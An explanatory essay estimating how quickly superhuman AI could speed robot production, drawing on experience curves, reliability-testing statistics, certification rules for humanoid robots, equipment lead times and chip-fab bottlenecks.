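Process tuning is one reason why products become cheaper as factories make more of them. An experience curve describes the overall pattern, in which unit cost falls by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production (the total number ever made). This is also known as Wright's law. If costs halve after *n* doublings, then:

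**Unit cost = cost of the first unit × *Q*^(−1/*n*)**

*Q* is cumulative production. When *n* is 1, each doubling of *Q* halves the cost. When *n* is 3, each doubling cuts the cost by about 21%, so it takes three doublings to halve it.

Forethought collected values of *n* from other industries because it found no trustworthy data for robots. The last column converts them into percentages.

| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost (*n*) | Fall in cost per doubling |
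|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 24 to 50% |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 7 to 50% |
| Energy | 2 to 10 | 7 to 29% |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 | 13 to 29% |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 | 7 to 29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% |
| Robots (ARK Invest) | 1 | 50% |

These numbers are not all comparable, because the figures for agriculture, chips and the whole economy count doublings of total research spending, not of units made. Chip production has presumably grown much faster than research spending, so the value for chips would be higher if it counted units. The investment firm ARK Invest doesn't provide the raw data behind its figure for robots.

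Forethought uses the table to estimate that it takes one to five doublings for the growth rate of robots to double. The estimate assumes that robots will multiply twice as fast if they become twice as easy to make. That assumption requires factories, mines and power stations to become cheaper too, and Forethought acknowledges that any equipment with a slower experience curve could hold back the rest. Binder's model gives a reason to take this risk seriously, because robots are a small part of the cost of an automated economy.

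The first few doublings of cumulative humanoid production also require relatively few robots, because fewer than 100,000 had ever been made when Forethought wrote its note. Seven doublings from 100,000 would bring the total to 12.8 million and, if *n* is 3, cut the cost to a fifth. Doubling the cumulative production of steel or machine tools would take far longer, because the world has already made so much of both.

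The curves can't continue forever, either. Forethought estimates that sunlight could power about 100 trillion humanoids, a billion times as many as had been made at the time. With that much growth, an *n* of 3 would reduce a doubling time of one year to a few hours, and an *n* of 1 would reduce it to less than a second. The second result is absurd, but Forethought only needed to show that its estimate of days or weeks was achievable.

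### Would AI learn more from each robot?

All these values come from industries in which people did the learning. A commenter on Forethought's note argued that the slope of the curve should depend on intelligence, because a superintelligence would need fewer experiments and less hands-on experience, so its costs would halve after fewer doublings. The commenter expected data on car companies to already show different slopes.

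One of the note's authors thought that superintelligence might learn ten times as much from each robot. This gain would come only once, when AI takes over, and progress would then follow the same curve as with human engineers. If human engineers needed 100 billion robots to reach a doubling time of one month, AI would need 10 billion.

The author mainly argued that a steeper curve, with AI's costs continuing to fall faster than those of human engineers, implies an ever-wider gap in how much each learns per robot. The gap might start at a factor of ten and later exceed a factor of a thousand, but there is no obvious reason for it to grow.

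The reader replied that very large gaps do occur, because skilled people sometimes succeed on the first attempt where others would need trial and error. Modern engineers can calculate how much weight a rope bridge will carry and build one that holds a hundred men, while an ancient culture might have needed a thousand failed bridges to reach the same design. The reader also argued that learning can stop altogether. If ten-year-olds ran a robot company, they might never make a working robot, however many they built. Firewood probably cost about the same for most of human history, even though production grew enormously, until machines took over logging.

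The author accepted that experience curves can plateau, and that humans might reach a plateau before AI did. But AI would then have continued along the same curve after humans stopped, rather than having been on a steeper one from the start. The author also conceded that AI's curve might be steeper if experience curves flatten mainly because complex technology becomes too difficult for people to improve. AI might even discover a better way of doing research, as humans did with the scientific method, and learn perhaps 10,000 times as much per robot.

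The rope bridge shows how large the gain can be, but it is little help in estimating the slope. Engineers can calculate the strength of a bridge because they already understand the forces and can measure the rope. AI would still need some worn gearboxes to learn how a new robot gearbox wears.

### How much faster would the number of robots grow?

Suppose AI learns *k* times as much from each robot. A factory that has made *Q* robots then has as much effective experience as one run by people that has made *kQ*. If growth speeds up in proportion to the fall in cost, then:

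**Increase in growth rate = *k*^(1/*n*)**

| Learning per robot (*k*) | *n* = 1 | *n* = 3 | *n* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10x | 2.2x | 1.6x |
| 100 times | 100x | 4.6x | 2.5x |
| 10,000 times | 10,000x | 22x | 6.3x |

With the whole economy's value of *n*, learning ten times as much per robot would roughly double the growth rate. Making growth ten times faster would require learning a thousand times as much per robot. Learning ten times as much would be enough only under the most optimistic curve.

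The experiments on process tuning provide little direct evidence for a *k* of ten. In the etching game, the best combined team needed half as much money as the best engineer. A *k* of 2 with an *n* of 3 would speed up growth by only 26%. Superhuman AI should do better than a 2023 algorithm, and it could also learn from mistakes in design, maintenance and purchasing that these experiments don't cover, so ten is a reasonable guess.

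This gain and Forethought's factor of two to four for better-run factories may include some of the same improvements, such as fewer rejected parts and shorter stoppages, so multiplying them without checking for overlap would also be a mistake.

The dispute about slopes matters less during the first few doublings than it might seem. This table assumes that the first doubling would take a year with human learning, and that *n* is 3, or 1.5 for the steeper curve. The length of each doubling depends on the experience available when it starts.

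| How AI learns | Time for three doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| No better than people | 2.4 years | 4.4 years |
| Ten times as much from every robot, including past ones | 1.1 years | 2.0 years |
| Ten times as much, but only from new robots | 1.8 years | 2.7 years |
| On a curve twice as steep | 2.0 years | 2.7 years |

A one-off gain helps most early on if it also applies to past production, but that requires good records. AI can't learn ten times as much from an old robot if its makers kept no data on how they built it or why it broke. If the gain applies only to new robots, it takes a doubling or two to have most of its effect.

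The steeper curve eventually gives the shorter doubling time. By the tenth doubling, it would cut the doubling time to about six days, compared with three weeks for the one-off gain that includes past robots. Neither figure includes construction time.

All these calculations assume that making more units causes costs to fall, which the data behind experience curves don't prove. Suppose outside research makes a machine 10% cheaper every year, no matter how many are built, and cumulative production doubles every two years. The cost would fall by 19% per doubling, which looks like an experience curve with an *n* of about 3.3. If robots then doubled cumulative production in a month, the cost would fall by less than 1%, because only a month of research would have passed.

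That would make the acceleration Forethought expects much weaker if research continued at its usual pace. But superhuman AI might speed up the research too, and costs could then fall before factories had made many more robots. The result would depend on how much of the research was thinking rather than waiting for physical tests.

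## How far can physical testing and certification be shortened?

Engineers can shorten some physical tests by testing more robots at once, but others take months regardless. Testing a hundred robots for ten days could show that random breakdowns are rare, but not that a gearbox will still work after two years. Certification then adds paperwork and waiting.

### Tests that more robots can shorten

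Suppose a company wants to know whether its robot's arm survives a fall. If a share *R* of all such arms would survive, the chance that *n* arms picked at random all survive is *R*^*n*. The company can claim a reliability of *R* with confidence *C* if a worse design would have passed the same test with a probability of at most 1 − *C*. With no failures allowed, it therefore needs:

**n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)**

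Showing 90% reliability at 90% confidence requires testing 22 arms. At the same confidence level, showing 99% reliability requires 230 arms, and 99.9% requires about 2,300. If the company has enough arms and test rigs, it can drop-test them all on the same day.

Breakdowns during normal work need a different measure, the mean time between failures (MTBF). If the failure rate is constant, a robot with an MTBF of *M* hours runs for *t* hours without failing with probability e^(−*t*/*M*). Putting this in place of *R* gives:

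**Total test hours = −M × ln(1 − C)**

Demonstrating a mean time between failures (MTBF) at 90% confidence takes a total of 2.30 times that MTBF in running time without a failure, which matches the table in NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, part of the US government's handbook of engineering statistics. For an MTBF of 10,000 hours, that is about 23,000 robot-hours, or just under ten days with 100 robots running continuously. China produced more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard*, so a large manufacturer could easily spare 100.

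NIST warns that a test that allows no failures often rejects good products. A robot with a true MTBF of 20,000 hours, twice the requirement, would pass only 32% of the time. Allowing four failures would raise its chances to 63%, but the test would then take 33 days. AI could avoid the longer test by designing a robot that far exceeds the requirement. With a true MTBF of 100,000 hours, the robot would pass the ten-day test 79% of the time.

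### Tests that need elapsed time

These calculations treat ten robots running for 100 hours as equivalent to one robot running for 1,000. That works for failures that are equally likely at any age, but not for wear. A gearbox meant to last 20,000 hours takes 2.3 years to reach that age, even if it runs nonstop.

Very short tests can also make a product look less reliable than it is, because a few badly made units tend to fail early. A US military standard quoted in slides by NASA (2023) therefore calls for life tests long enough that early failures don't dominate the results.

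More gearboxes can partly replace a longer test if engineers know how quickly the failure rate rises with age. A common model, the Weibull distribution, describes this with a number *β*. When *β* is 1, the failure rate is constant, and higher values mean that failures bunch together late in life. To show that a share *R* of gearboxes will last *L* hours by testing them for only *t* hours, engineers need:

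**n = [ln(1 − C) / ln(R)] × (L/t)^β**

This table shows how many gearboxes must survive to demonstrate, at 90% confidence, that 90% would last 20,000 hours.

| Length of test | *β* = 1 | *β* = 2 | *β* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 hours (2.3 years) | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 10,000 hours (14 months) | 44 | 88 | 175 |
| 2,000 hours (83 days) | 219 | 2,186 | 21,855 |

With a *β* of 3, a ten-day test would need over 12 million gearboxes. A company might have that many during an industrial boom, but only after it had committed to the design.

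The engineers would also have to know *β* in advance. According to NIST, estimates of *β* are usually reasonable after at least ten failures and often very inaccurate after fewer than five. A good new gearbox will produce no failures in a short test, so the engineers would have to estimate *β* from older gearboxes that wear in a similar way.

### Ageing parts faster

Engineers can shorten durability tests by running parts in harsher conditions, such as heavier loads or higher temperatures. If these conditions age a gearbox ten times faster, 20,000 hours of wear takes 2,000 hours, or 83 days. Engineers call this speedup the acceleration factor.

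For ageing caused by chemical reactions, engineers often use the Arrhenius equation:

**Acceleration factor = e^[(E/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]**

*T*₁ and *T*₂ are the normal and test temperatures in kelvin, *k* is a physical constant, and *E* is the activation energy, which measures how strongly the reaction's speed depends on temperature. In NIST's example, raising the temperature from 25°C to 125°C speeds up ageing 133 times if *E* is 0.5 electronvolts, but 17,597 times if it is 1.0. An engineer who assumed the higher value when the lower one was correct would overestimate the part's life by a factor of about 130.

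Mechanical wear is harder to speed up. In a model that NIST gives for cracks in solder, doubling the temperature swing makes the solder fail after about a quarter as many cycles. Ageing the solder ten times faster with a wider swing alone would take a swing about 3.2 times as wide, such as 63°C instead of 20°C. For ball bearings, a common rule is that life falls with the cube of the load, so ageing them ten times faster takes about 2.2 times the normal load.

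Conditions this harsh can cause failures that would never happen in normal use. Heat might thin the gearbox's grease until the teeth scrape against each other, and the engineers might then spend weeks fixing the problem. The test can also miss real failures, which is more dangerous. Heat might age the rubber seals 50 times faster while barely affecting fatigue in the teeth, so a gearbox that survived 83 days in an oven could still break a tooth within its first year of work.

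Engineers can check for this by testing at several levels of stress. If the same process causes the failures at every level, harsher conditions should shorten the failure times without changing *β*. But this check needs some failures under mild conditions, which take the longest to appear. Superhuman AI can help choose the stress levels, but it can't make the mild test finish sooner.

### Replacing tests with better predictions

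A better model of failure can sometimes predict a breakdown long before it happens. Suppose a gear wears at a steady rate and fails once it has lost 100 micrometres of metal. Engineers who measure a loss of 5 micrometres after 1,000 hours can predict a life of 20,000 hours. AI could combine such measurements with vibration readings and data on particles in the grease. This works less well for cracks, which may grow invisibly for years and then spread quickly.

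Engineers can also take credit for what they already know. In one of NIST's methods, they agree on an MTBF that they think the robot is equally likely to beat or miss. They start with deliberately weak confidence in this guess and update it with the test results. If the robot then runs without failing, the test required for 90% confidence shrinks to:

**Test hours = 2.30 × required MTBF − 0.69 × guessed MTBF**

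If the requirement is 10,000 hours and the guess is 20,000, the robots need to run for a total of about 9,100 hours instead of 23,000. With 100 robots, those 9,100 hours would take less than four days. If the guess is more than about 33,000 hours, the formula requires no test. The company would then be relying entirely on the guess, which could be disastrous if it were wrong.

An AI with a long record of accurate predictions would deserve more trust than a committee's guess, but it could build that record only by comparing its predictions with completed tests. In *Reliability Test Planning Guidance 3.0*, the US Defense Department's test office (DOT&E) accepts evidence from other sources when full operational tests cost too much, but it wants planners to explain where the evidence came from and warns against pooling it all into one average.

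AI might also fix faults after fewer test hours. In a common model, as engineers find and correct weaknesses in a prototype, its mean time between failures (MTBF) rises as a power of the hours tested. NIST suggests an exponent of about 0.3 for a conservative estimate and 0.5 for an optimistic one. Raising the MTBF tenfold from its value after one hour would take about 2,150 hours with an exponent of 0.3, but only 100 with 0.5. NIST cautions that times this short are unrealistic, since engineers still need to see failures, install repairs and check that they work. Superhuman AI could diagnose each failure almost immediately, so installing and checking repairs would take most of the time.

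All of these methods work best for familiar parts. Years of records on an existing gearbox might let a company skip most of the life test, whereas a new material has no such records. This is another reason for an AI to choose a conventional design when time is short.

### What a robot maker has to show today

Safety approval is mostly about whether a machine might hurt someone, and only partly about whether it lasts. The main international standard for ordinary industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot, and part 2 covers its installation in a workplace. According to the website Humanoid Liability, the 2025 edition of part 2 includes requirements for robots that share space with people, which were previously in a separate document.

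An example is the MR-1, a robot arm designed to work at high speed without a fence. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that a Finnish testing company had certified the arm to ISO 10218-1 and to ISO 13849-1, which covers the parts of a control system that keep people safe. The arm has 47 safety functions, each certified to PL d, a level that allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

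Proving this by testing alone would take 2.3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or 2.6 years with 100 robots. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of the components and from how well the circuits detect faults and back each other up. Much of a robot's safety case is therefore already analysis, which AI could do faster.

A walking robot poses an extra problem because it may fall on someone if its power is cut. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around, and the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that have to balance. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. In ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, said the project was approved in May 2025 and publication is planned for about May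 2028.

ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* was still a committee draft in mid-2026. It will apply only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and a later part will cover installation. DIN, the German standards body, lists a related project to adopt it as a European standard.

Companies don't have to wait until 2028 to sell walking robots. Standards are voluntary, although Franklin points out that customers and regulators can make them compulsory in practice by asking for a certificate. In the EU, a company can meet the law's basic safety requirements without a dedicated standard. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and the state of the art until official standards appear. Selling a robot without a dedicated standard therefore takes more analysis and carries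 more legal uncertainty.

The EU Machinery Regulation will replace an older directive from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but the law firm Gowling WLG explains in *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) that an independent body must assess safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The firm reads this as covering any machine that uses machine learning to keep people safe. On that reading, a humanoid would need an outside assessment if it relied on a neural network to avoid workers, but might not if it used the network only to pick up parts and relied on conventional sensors for safety.

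The rules for AI in machinery are also still changing. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* reports that in May 2026 EU lawmakers removed machinery from the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add similar safeguards to the Machinery Regulation. The article criticises this gap because manufacturers have no equivalent AI-specific legal duties until then. For now, a company designing a robot has fewer AI rules to satisfy, but it may have to redo part of its assessment in 2028.

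### Car parts and aircraft

Robot makers that want very large volumes also need to know that every copy will be as good as the approved one. Carmakers check this through the production part approval process (PPAP), a customer requirement rather than a legal one. Before mass production, a supplier makes a trial batch in the final factory, with the final tools and at the final production speed. The usual minimum is 300 parts from a run of one to eight hours.

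The supplier measures the parts, tests the material, and prepares a file with up to 18 kinds of evidence. These include an analysis of how the part and the process could fail, a check of the measuring instruments, and a plan for catching defects. For important dimensions, carmakers often want the average measurement to be at least five standard deviations inside the nearest tolerance limit. The carmaker then approves the part, approves it temporarily, or rejects it.

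The trial run is rarely the slow step. Figure's moulding and stamping machines make a part in under 20 seconds, so 300 copies would take at most 100 minutes. The delay comes from making the production tools, finishing any durability tests, and preparing and reviewing the file. AI could write most of the file before the tools arrived, and for all 10,000 unique parts of a robot like Optimus at once, but it would still have to wait for the measurements.

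Aircraft certification is much slower. Boeing launched the 787 airliner in April 2004, first flew it in December 2009 and obtained US certification in August 2011. Design and production problems account for much of the seven years, but the final 20 months included extensive flight tests. Regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to happen less than about once per billion flight hours. To demonstrate that by flying alone, 1,000 aircraft would have to fly for more than 260 years, so here too most of the evidence has to come from analysis and from tests of individual parts.

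US aircraft rules allow certification before engineers have finished testing the airframe for metal fatigue. Until the test ends, no aircraft may fly more than half as many cycles as the test airframe has completed. Robot makers could use the same approach, putting robots to work while a few test gearboxes stay well ahead of them in completed cycles. The life test would not delay the first delivery, but if a test gearbox failed, the company would have to repair every robot already made.

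### Tests, paperwork and queues

Official rule-writing processes show how much of the waiting is unrelated to physical tests. The Chinese entry comes from *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026), a Russian news report by 72news.ru on nine mandatory humanoid standards that China's industry ministry has proposed. The EU entry comes from Murphy's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* (2026).

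| Process | Duration | Main reason for the time |
|---|---|---|
| Public comments on China's proposed humanoid standards | One week | Consultation |
| Developing each of the nine Chinese standards | 18 months planned | Drafting and agreement |
| ISO 25785-1, from approval to publication | 36 months planned | Agreement among experts |
| Preparing for the EU Machinery Regulation | 42 months | Time for companies to adapt |
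| Boeing 787, from first flight to certification | 20 months | Flight tests, analysis and review |

More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the ISO standard, and they met in Boston, Barcelona and Seoul in the first year of work. AI could draft the text in minutes and suggest compromises, but the experts would still have to agree. Franklin considers three years fast for this kind of work. A government can choose to move faster, as China did with its one-week comment period.

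A shortage of experts causes some of the delay. CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) asks the EU to postpone the new cybersecurity requirements to December 2027, partly so that manufacturers have time to hire or train specialists. Superhuman AI could supply that expertise almost immediately, both for cybersecurity and for most work on risk assessments and test reports.

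The hypothetical robot project's schedule included six months for certification. Suppose, for illustration, that two months go to tests, two to paperwork and two to waiting for reviewers.

| Change | Tests | Paperwork | Queues | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months | 6 months |
| AI does the paperwork 100 times faster | 2 months | Under a day | 2 months | 4 months |
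| More test units and better models also halve the testing time | 1 month | Under a day | 2 months | 3 months |
| AI reviewers also cut the queue to a week | 1 month | Under a day | 1 week | 1.3 months |
| Government waives the paperwork and review | 1 month | None | None | 1 month |

The largest saving after the paperwork depends on whether regulators and testing companies use AI too. If they do, a waiver saves only about another week. Otherwise, their queues could get longer, because companies with AI designers would probably submit more robots and much longer documents.

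Even much faster certification might not bring the robot to market sooner, because in the version of the invented project where stages overlap, tooling and supply take longer than certification.

### Waiving the rules

Governments could remove most of the paperwork and queues by decree, as they do in the special economic zones of AI 2027, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues. In the scenario, governments do this because of military competition, and the promised wealth makes resistance unlikely. Governments have also relaxed approval procedures in real emergencies, as they did for some vaccines during the pandemic. But some regulation remains in AI 2027, where new medicines move through the US drug regulator at a record but "still excruciatingly slow" speed.

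Robots that work only in unstaffed factories have an even better case for lighter approval. Most of the safety functions on an arm like the MR-1 exist to keep it from hitting people, and a walking robot that falls over in an empty building can't injure anyone. The first robots in an industrial boom would probably work in factories, so their makers could postpone the harder problem of making robots safe around the public.

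Current law doesn't automatically exempt such robots. The French occupational-risk body EUROGIP says the Machinery Regulation applies before a machine is put into service in the EU, as well as before it is sold, so a company can't necessarily avoid the rules by building robots for its own plant. But the risk assessment should be much simpler if technicians enter only when the machines have stopped. Fires, explosions and cyberattacks would remain risks, since they can affect people outside the building.

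For factory robots, the argument for waivers seems largely correct. A determined government could cut approval time from months to days without much danger to the public. But it couldn't waive the manufacturer's need to test whether the robot works, and a company about to make millions of copies would have strong financial reasons to run those tests.

### A fault copied into a million robots

Suppose factories make a million robots a month, as in AI 2027, and every robot contains a gearbox that should last 20,000 hours but wears out after 5,000. If the robots worked around the clock, the first ones would break down after almost seven months. By then, the factories would have made nearly seven million robots with the same fault, and the older ones would start failing faster than working robots could replace the gearboxes.

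A life test that aged the gearbox ten times faster would reveal the fault in about three weeks. If production started on the same day as the test, about 700,000 robots would need new gearboxes. Waiting for the result would avoid those replacements, but the company would lose three weeks of output. The better choice depends on how likely the fault is and how difficult the gearbox is to replace. AI could estimate both, but an overconfident estimate would affect every robot.

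Even a careful safety calculation can be wrong. Boeing estimated that a battery on its 787 would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, two batteries failed within ten days, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours in total. Regulators grounded all 50 aircraft in service for about three months. The 787 had already been certified, so certification doesn't guarantee that a fault shared by a whole fleet will be found.

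Fast growth makes ageing faults harder to notice, because most robots are young. A robot running nonstop takes about 2.3 years to reach 20,000 hours. If the number of robots doubles every year and none retire, only about a fifth are older than that. If it doubles every month, fewer than one in 100 million are. The manufacturer would then have almost no evidence from the field about how its gearboxes behave after 20,000 hours, despite having far more robots than any company today.

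But a robot in such an economy might not need to last that long, for the same reason as Binder's one-year solar panels. A gearbox built for one year of continuous work has to survive 8,760 hours, so a test that ages it ten times faster than normal use would take 37 days instead of 83. Cheaper, shorter-lived parts would also make a recall less costly.

Manufacturers could limit the damage further by using two or three gearbox designs from the start, so that a fault in one design couldn't stop the whole fleet. They would need more tools and more tests, but they could run those tests at the same time. If each week in the test laboratory really ages a gearbox by ten weeks, the test gearboxes would stay far more worn than those in the working robots. Manufacturers could then begin production without waiting for the full result, at the risk of having to replace several weeks' worth of gearboxes.

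## How far can supplier lead times and factory construction be shortened?

When the steps of the hypothetical project overlap, the eight months of tooling and supply determine when production can start. Mass production also needs a factory, which requires transformers, machine tools and precision gears that many other companies want to buy.

An industry can have long lead times and still have high output. Even if a gearbox takes three months to make, ten plants can make ten times as many as one. Some of the disagreement about AI and manufacturing comes from treating the time it takes to make one machine as a limit on how many machines an industry can make each year.

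### Building the factory

Denain and Rivière give six to nine months for building a robot factory in China if money is no object, compared with two years or more in most of the West. The usual time in China is 10 to 12 months. Their best example is Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, which went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* gives the plant's construction time as 168 days.

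Factories are built faster in China than in the West, probably mostly because of differences in permits, contracts, the supply of builders and the number of shifts they work. Physical limits can't explain much of the gap, since concrete hardens equally fast in both places. AI could prepare the plans and permit applications in days, but it couldn't make officials read them faster, and it couldn't supply more builders until it had robots.

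A Western company can avoid much of the wait by converting an old car plant, which takes six to ten months in the United States. Ford's 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville switched from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. An old plant presumably already has a large power connection, which may save more time than having the building.

Binder suggests that robot crews working around the clock could put up factory buildings in three to six months. If the production line were installed at the same time, a plant could open in as little as three months. That would be eight times faster than a two-year Western project, but only two or three times faster than the best Chinese one. A tenfold speedup over the best Chinese projects would mean opening a factory in 18 to 27 days.

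The number of workers doesn't look like a serious limit. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take about 40,000 people, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000, most of whom could train during construction. The floor space estimate is uncertain because it assumes that factories reach 60% of the output per square foot that the robot maker Agility targets. Agility's plant currently makes a small fraction of that, but car factories already achieve similar output per square foot.

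### Waiting for equipment

Some machines a factory needs take longer to arrive than the building takes to put up. Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity between power stations, the grid and big users, have some of the longest waits. The averages in this table come from Wood Mackenzie's *Making the Connection* (2025), which draws on the consultancy's survey for the second quarter of 2025. Analysts at PwC put the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years, according to pv magazine USA (2026).

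The figures for chip-making machines come from *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, an essay by an engineer who develops AI tools at a Samsung chip plant in the United States. The other entries, including the time needed to make a transformer, come from Binder's series, mainly *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*.

| Equipment | Wait after ordering | Time to make one |
|---|---|---|
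| Transformer for a power station | 143 weeks on average | About 3 months |
| Other large power transformer | 128 weeks on average | About 3 months |
| Switchgear (switches and circuit breakers) | 44 weeks on average | Not reported |
| Gas turbine | Several years | Not reported |
| Machine that prints the finest chip circuits | 12 to 18 months | 4 to 5 months, or 7 to 9 with installation |
| Airliner | Several years | 9 to 12 months |
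| Standard factory machinery | Weeks | Not reported |
| Specialised factory machinery | Over a year | Not reported |

Buyers respond to long lead times by ordering early. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed the contract to sell their electricity to Microsoft.

Most of the wait for a transformer is a queue. As a rough rule:

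**Lead time ≈ orders ahead in the queue / yearly output + time to make one**

If a transformer takes about 13 weeks to make and arrives 128 weeks after the order, the other 115 weeks, or 90% of the wait, go to the queue and to preparation such as custom design and buying materials. If factories tripled their output and the orders ahead of a buyer stayed the same, the wait would fall to about 51 weeks.

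The way these waits have changed also suggests that orders are queuing for factory capacity. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* reports that the average transformer took around 50 weeks to arrive in 2021 and 120 in 2024. The time needed to wind copper or bake insulation can't have more than doubled in three years. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* found that suppliers' profit margins on power transformers had quadrupled, as one would expect when demand exceeds capacity. Waits for the small transformers on utility poles began to fall once utilities had stockpiled enough of them.

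Suppliers can't always expand quickly, even when prices are high. pv magazine USA mentions shortages of raw materials, and skilled workers can be scarce too. The Samsung engineer cites a forecast that 39% of technician jobs in chip factories may be vacant by 2030, but doesn't consider this a hard limit, because entry-level training takes only 8 to 10 weeks and a full qualification takes two years. AI could teach technicians faster and guide less experienced ones through a job.

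AI could also reduce the custom work. According to the trade fair CWIEME Berlin, manufacturers can't mass-produce large power transformers because each must meet a specific project's needs and pass its own tests. This customization is partly the buyers' choice. A company planning 20 identical factories could order 20 identical transformers, or design each factory to run on several smaller ones.

A single well-funded robot project could probably skip much of its suppliers' queues by buying other customers' places, but an entire industry can't, because every buyer who moves forward pushes another one back. An industrial boom would also add a huge number of orders, so faster engineering could lengthen lead times at first, when thousands of new designs reach the same suppliers.

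### Processes with a minimum duration

Some waiting would remain even with no queue and unlimited skilled labour. Binder lists several processes that AI can't simply speed up, including curing furnace linings, conditioning catalysts and hardening concrete. Factory-made concrete parts cure for about two weeks, and the Samsung engineer says ordinary concrete often takes around a month to reach full strength.

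Minimum production times are mostly days or weeks, much shorter than a two-year wait for a transformer. In Binder's model, a batch of steel takes three days to produce, aluminium or cement a week, and an advanced chip about 90 days. He assumes that AI could cut most production times to about a third, but he leaves the curing time for concrete unchanged.

Designers can also sometimes lower the minimum time by using thinner parts. During casting or heat treatment, the time heat takes to spread through a metal part grows with the square of the part's thickness, so halving the thickness cuts that time to a quarter. A machine frame bolted together from thin plates might be ready sooner than a single heavy casting, though it might vibrate more.

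Minimum lead times add up along a supply chain. To make more gearboxes, a supplier may need more grinding machines, whose maker may need more castings. If each step took three months and could start only after the previous one finished, a chain of four would take a year, even if no order waited in a queue.

### Would AI speed up chip manufacturing?

The Samsung engineer argues that physical limits leave AI little it can do to speed up the growth of chip capacity. The engineer defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do all digital office work at ten times human speed, and says it might complete the engineering work in a chip plant 100 to 1,000 times faster. But over the next two to three years, the engineer expects annual growth in the world's chip capacity to rise only from 7% to between 8.4% and 9.1%. For advanced chips, growth would rise from 14% to between 16.8% and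 18.2%, so capacity would double in a little over four years instead of 5.3.

The first obstacle is equipment. Only one company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits. The essay puts its output at about 65 a year. It also gives 65 as a quarterly figure, but that must be a mistake, because it would mean 260 a year, and the engineer would count 200 as a breakthrough. Each machine costs about $300 million and depends on specialised suppliers, some of which take a long time to grind optical parts.

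This argument is good for the next two or three years, since ASML can't ship machines whose parts its suppliers haven't started making, but it is weaker for later years. A mirror may take months to grind, but a supplier with ten times as many grinding machines could finish ten times as many mirrors in that time. The essay doesn't rule out that AI and a great deal of money could expand the suppliers.

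The second obstacle is yield. A new process for advanced chips has thousands of steps that interact in ways nobody fully understands, and a change in step 50 might cause defects in step 350. Engineers have to run real wafers, study the failures and adjust the process, which has historically taken one to two years.

If a wafer takes about three months to get through the plant, only four to eight rounds of learning fit into one to two years. An AI that learned as much in half as many rounds would save 6 to 12 months. That saving is plausible for superhuman AI, since pairing the best engineer with an algorithm halved the cost of finding a good recipe in the etching game. The AI could also save time by measuring wafers partway through production instead of waiting for finished chips. But the engineer points out that some faults appear only in volume production, when a plant runs perhaps 1,000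 wafers a day.

Construction is the third obstacle. It takes 18 to 38 months depending on the country, and the engineer expects better planning to save three to six months. Suppose AI saves three months in the fastest case and six in the slowest, and also halves the time spent on yield. A fast project would then take 21 months instead of 30, and a slow one 44 instead of 62. Both would be about 1.4 times as fast, which is a larger gain than the essay's 20 to 30% but far short of tenfold.

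The essay then concludes that humanoid robots would add little, because advanced chip plants are already automated except for maintenance and repair. This seems right for a working plant, but the essay says much less about how robots would affect building plants and making their equipment, which it considers the main bottlenecks. Humanoid robots would probably arrive too late to matter within three years anyway.

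The biggest weakness in the argument is that it doesn't show how the obstacles lead to the growth rates. Today's growth of 7% a year depends on how many plants chipmakers choose to build, as well as how long each one takes. If they started twice as many, capacity would eventually grow about twice as fast, even if every plant still took four years. The engineer is 70 to 80% confident in the analysis of the bottlenecks, but calls the 20 to 30% figure "ultimately a guess". The engineer relied heavily on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to research and write the essay, but reviewed every line.

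The same dispute came up in a discussion under *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, where one reader had expected advanced chips to be the main bottleneck to doubling the world's physical capital. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that the economy could make up for long lead times by expanding the chip industry more. The reader answered that this depends on whether massive spending can scale up an industry this complex, and that chips might become the bottleneck after the fourth doubling rather than the first. Someone else suggested that it might be hard to build many more EUV machines, but that making more of the older kinds of chips would be much easier.

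I think Binder is right about the long run, provided that AI doesn't need vastly more computing power than he assumes. The engineer is probably right that AI couldn't do much to increase the supply of advanced chips in its first two or three years. A robot designer might avoid part of the problem by using older chips inside the robot and running the most demanding AI in existing data centres.

### The cost of haste

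Building much faster than usual is expensive. Forethought rejected a doubling time of five months partly because factories would have to be built in weeks, a speedup of about 50 times. It expects this to be very costly and probably impossible without significant new technology.

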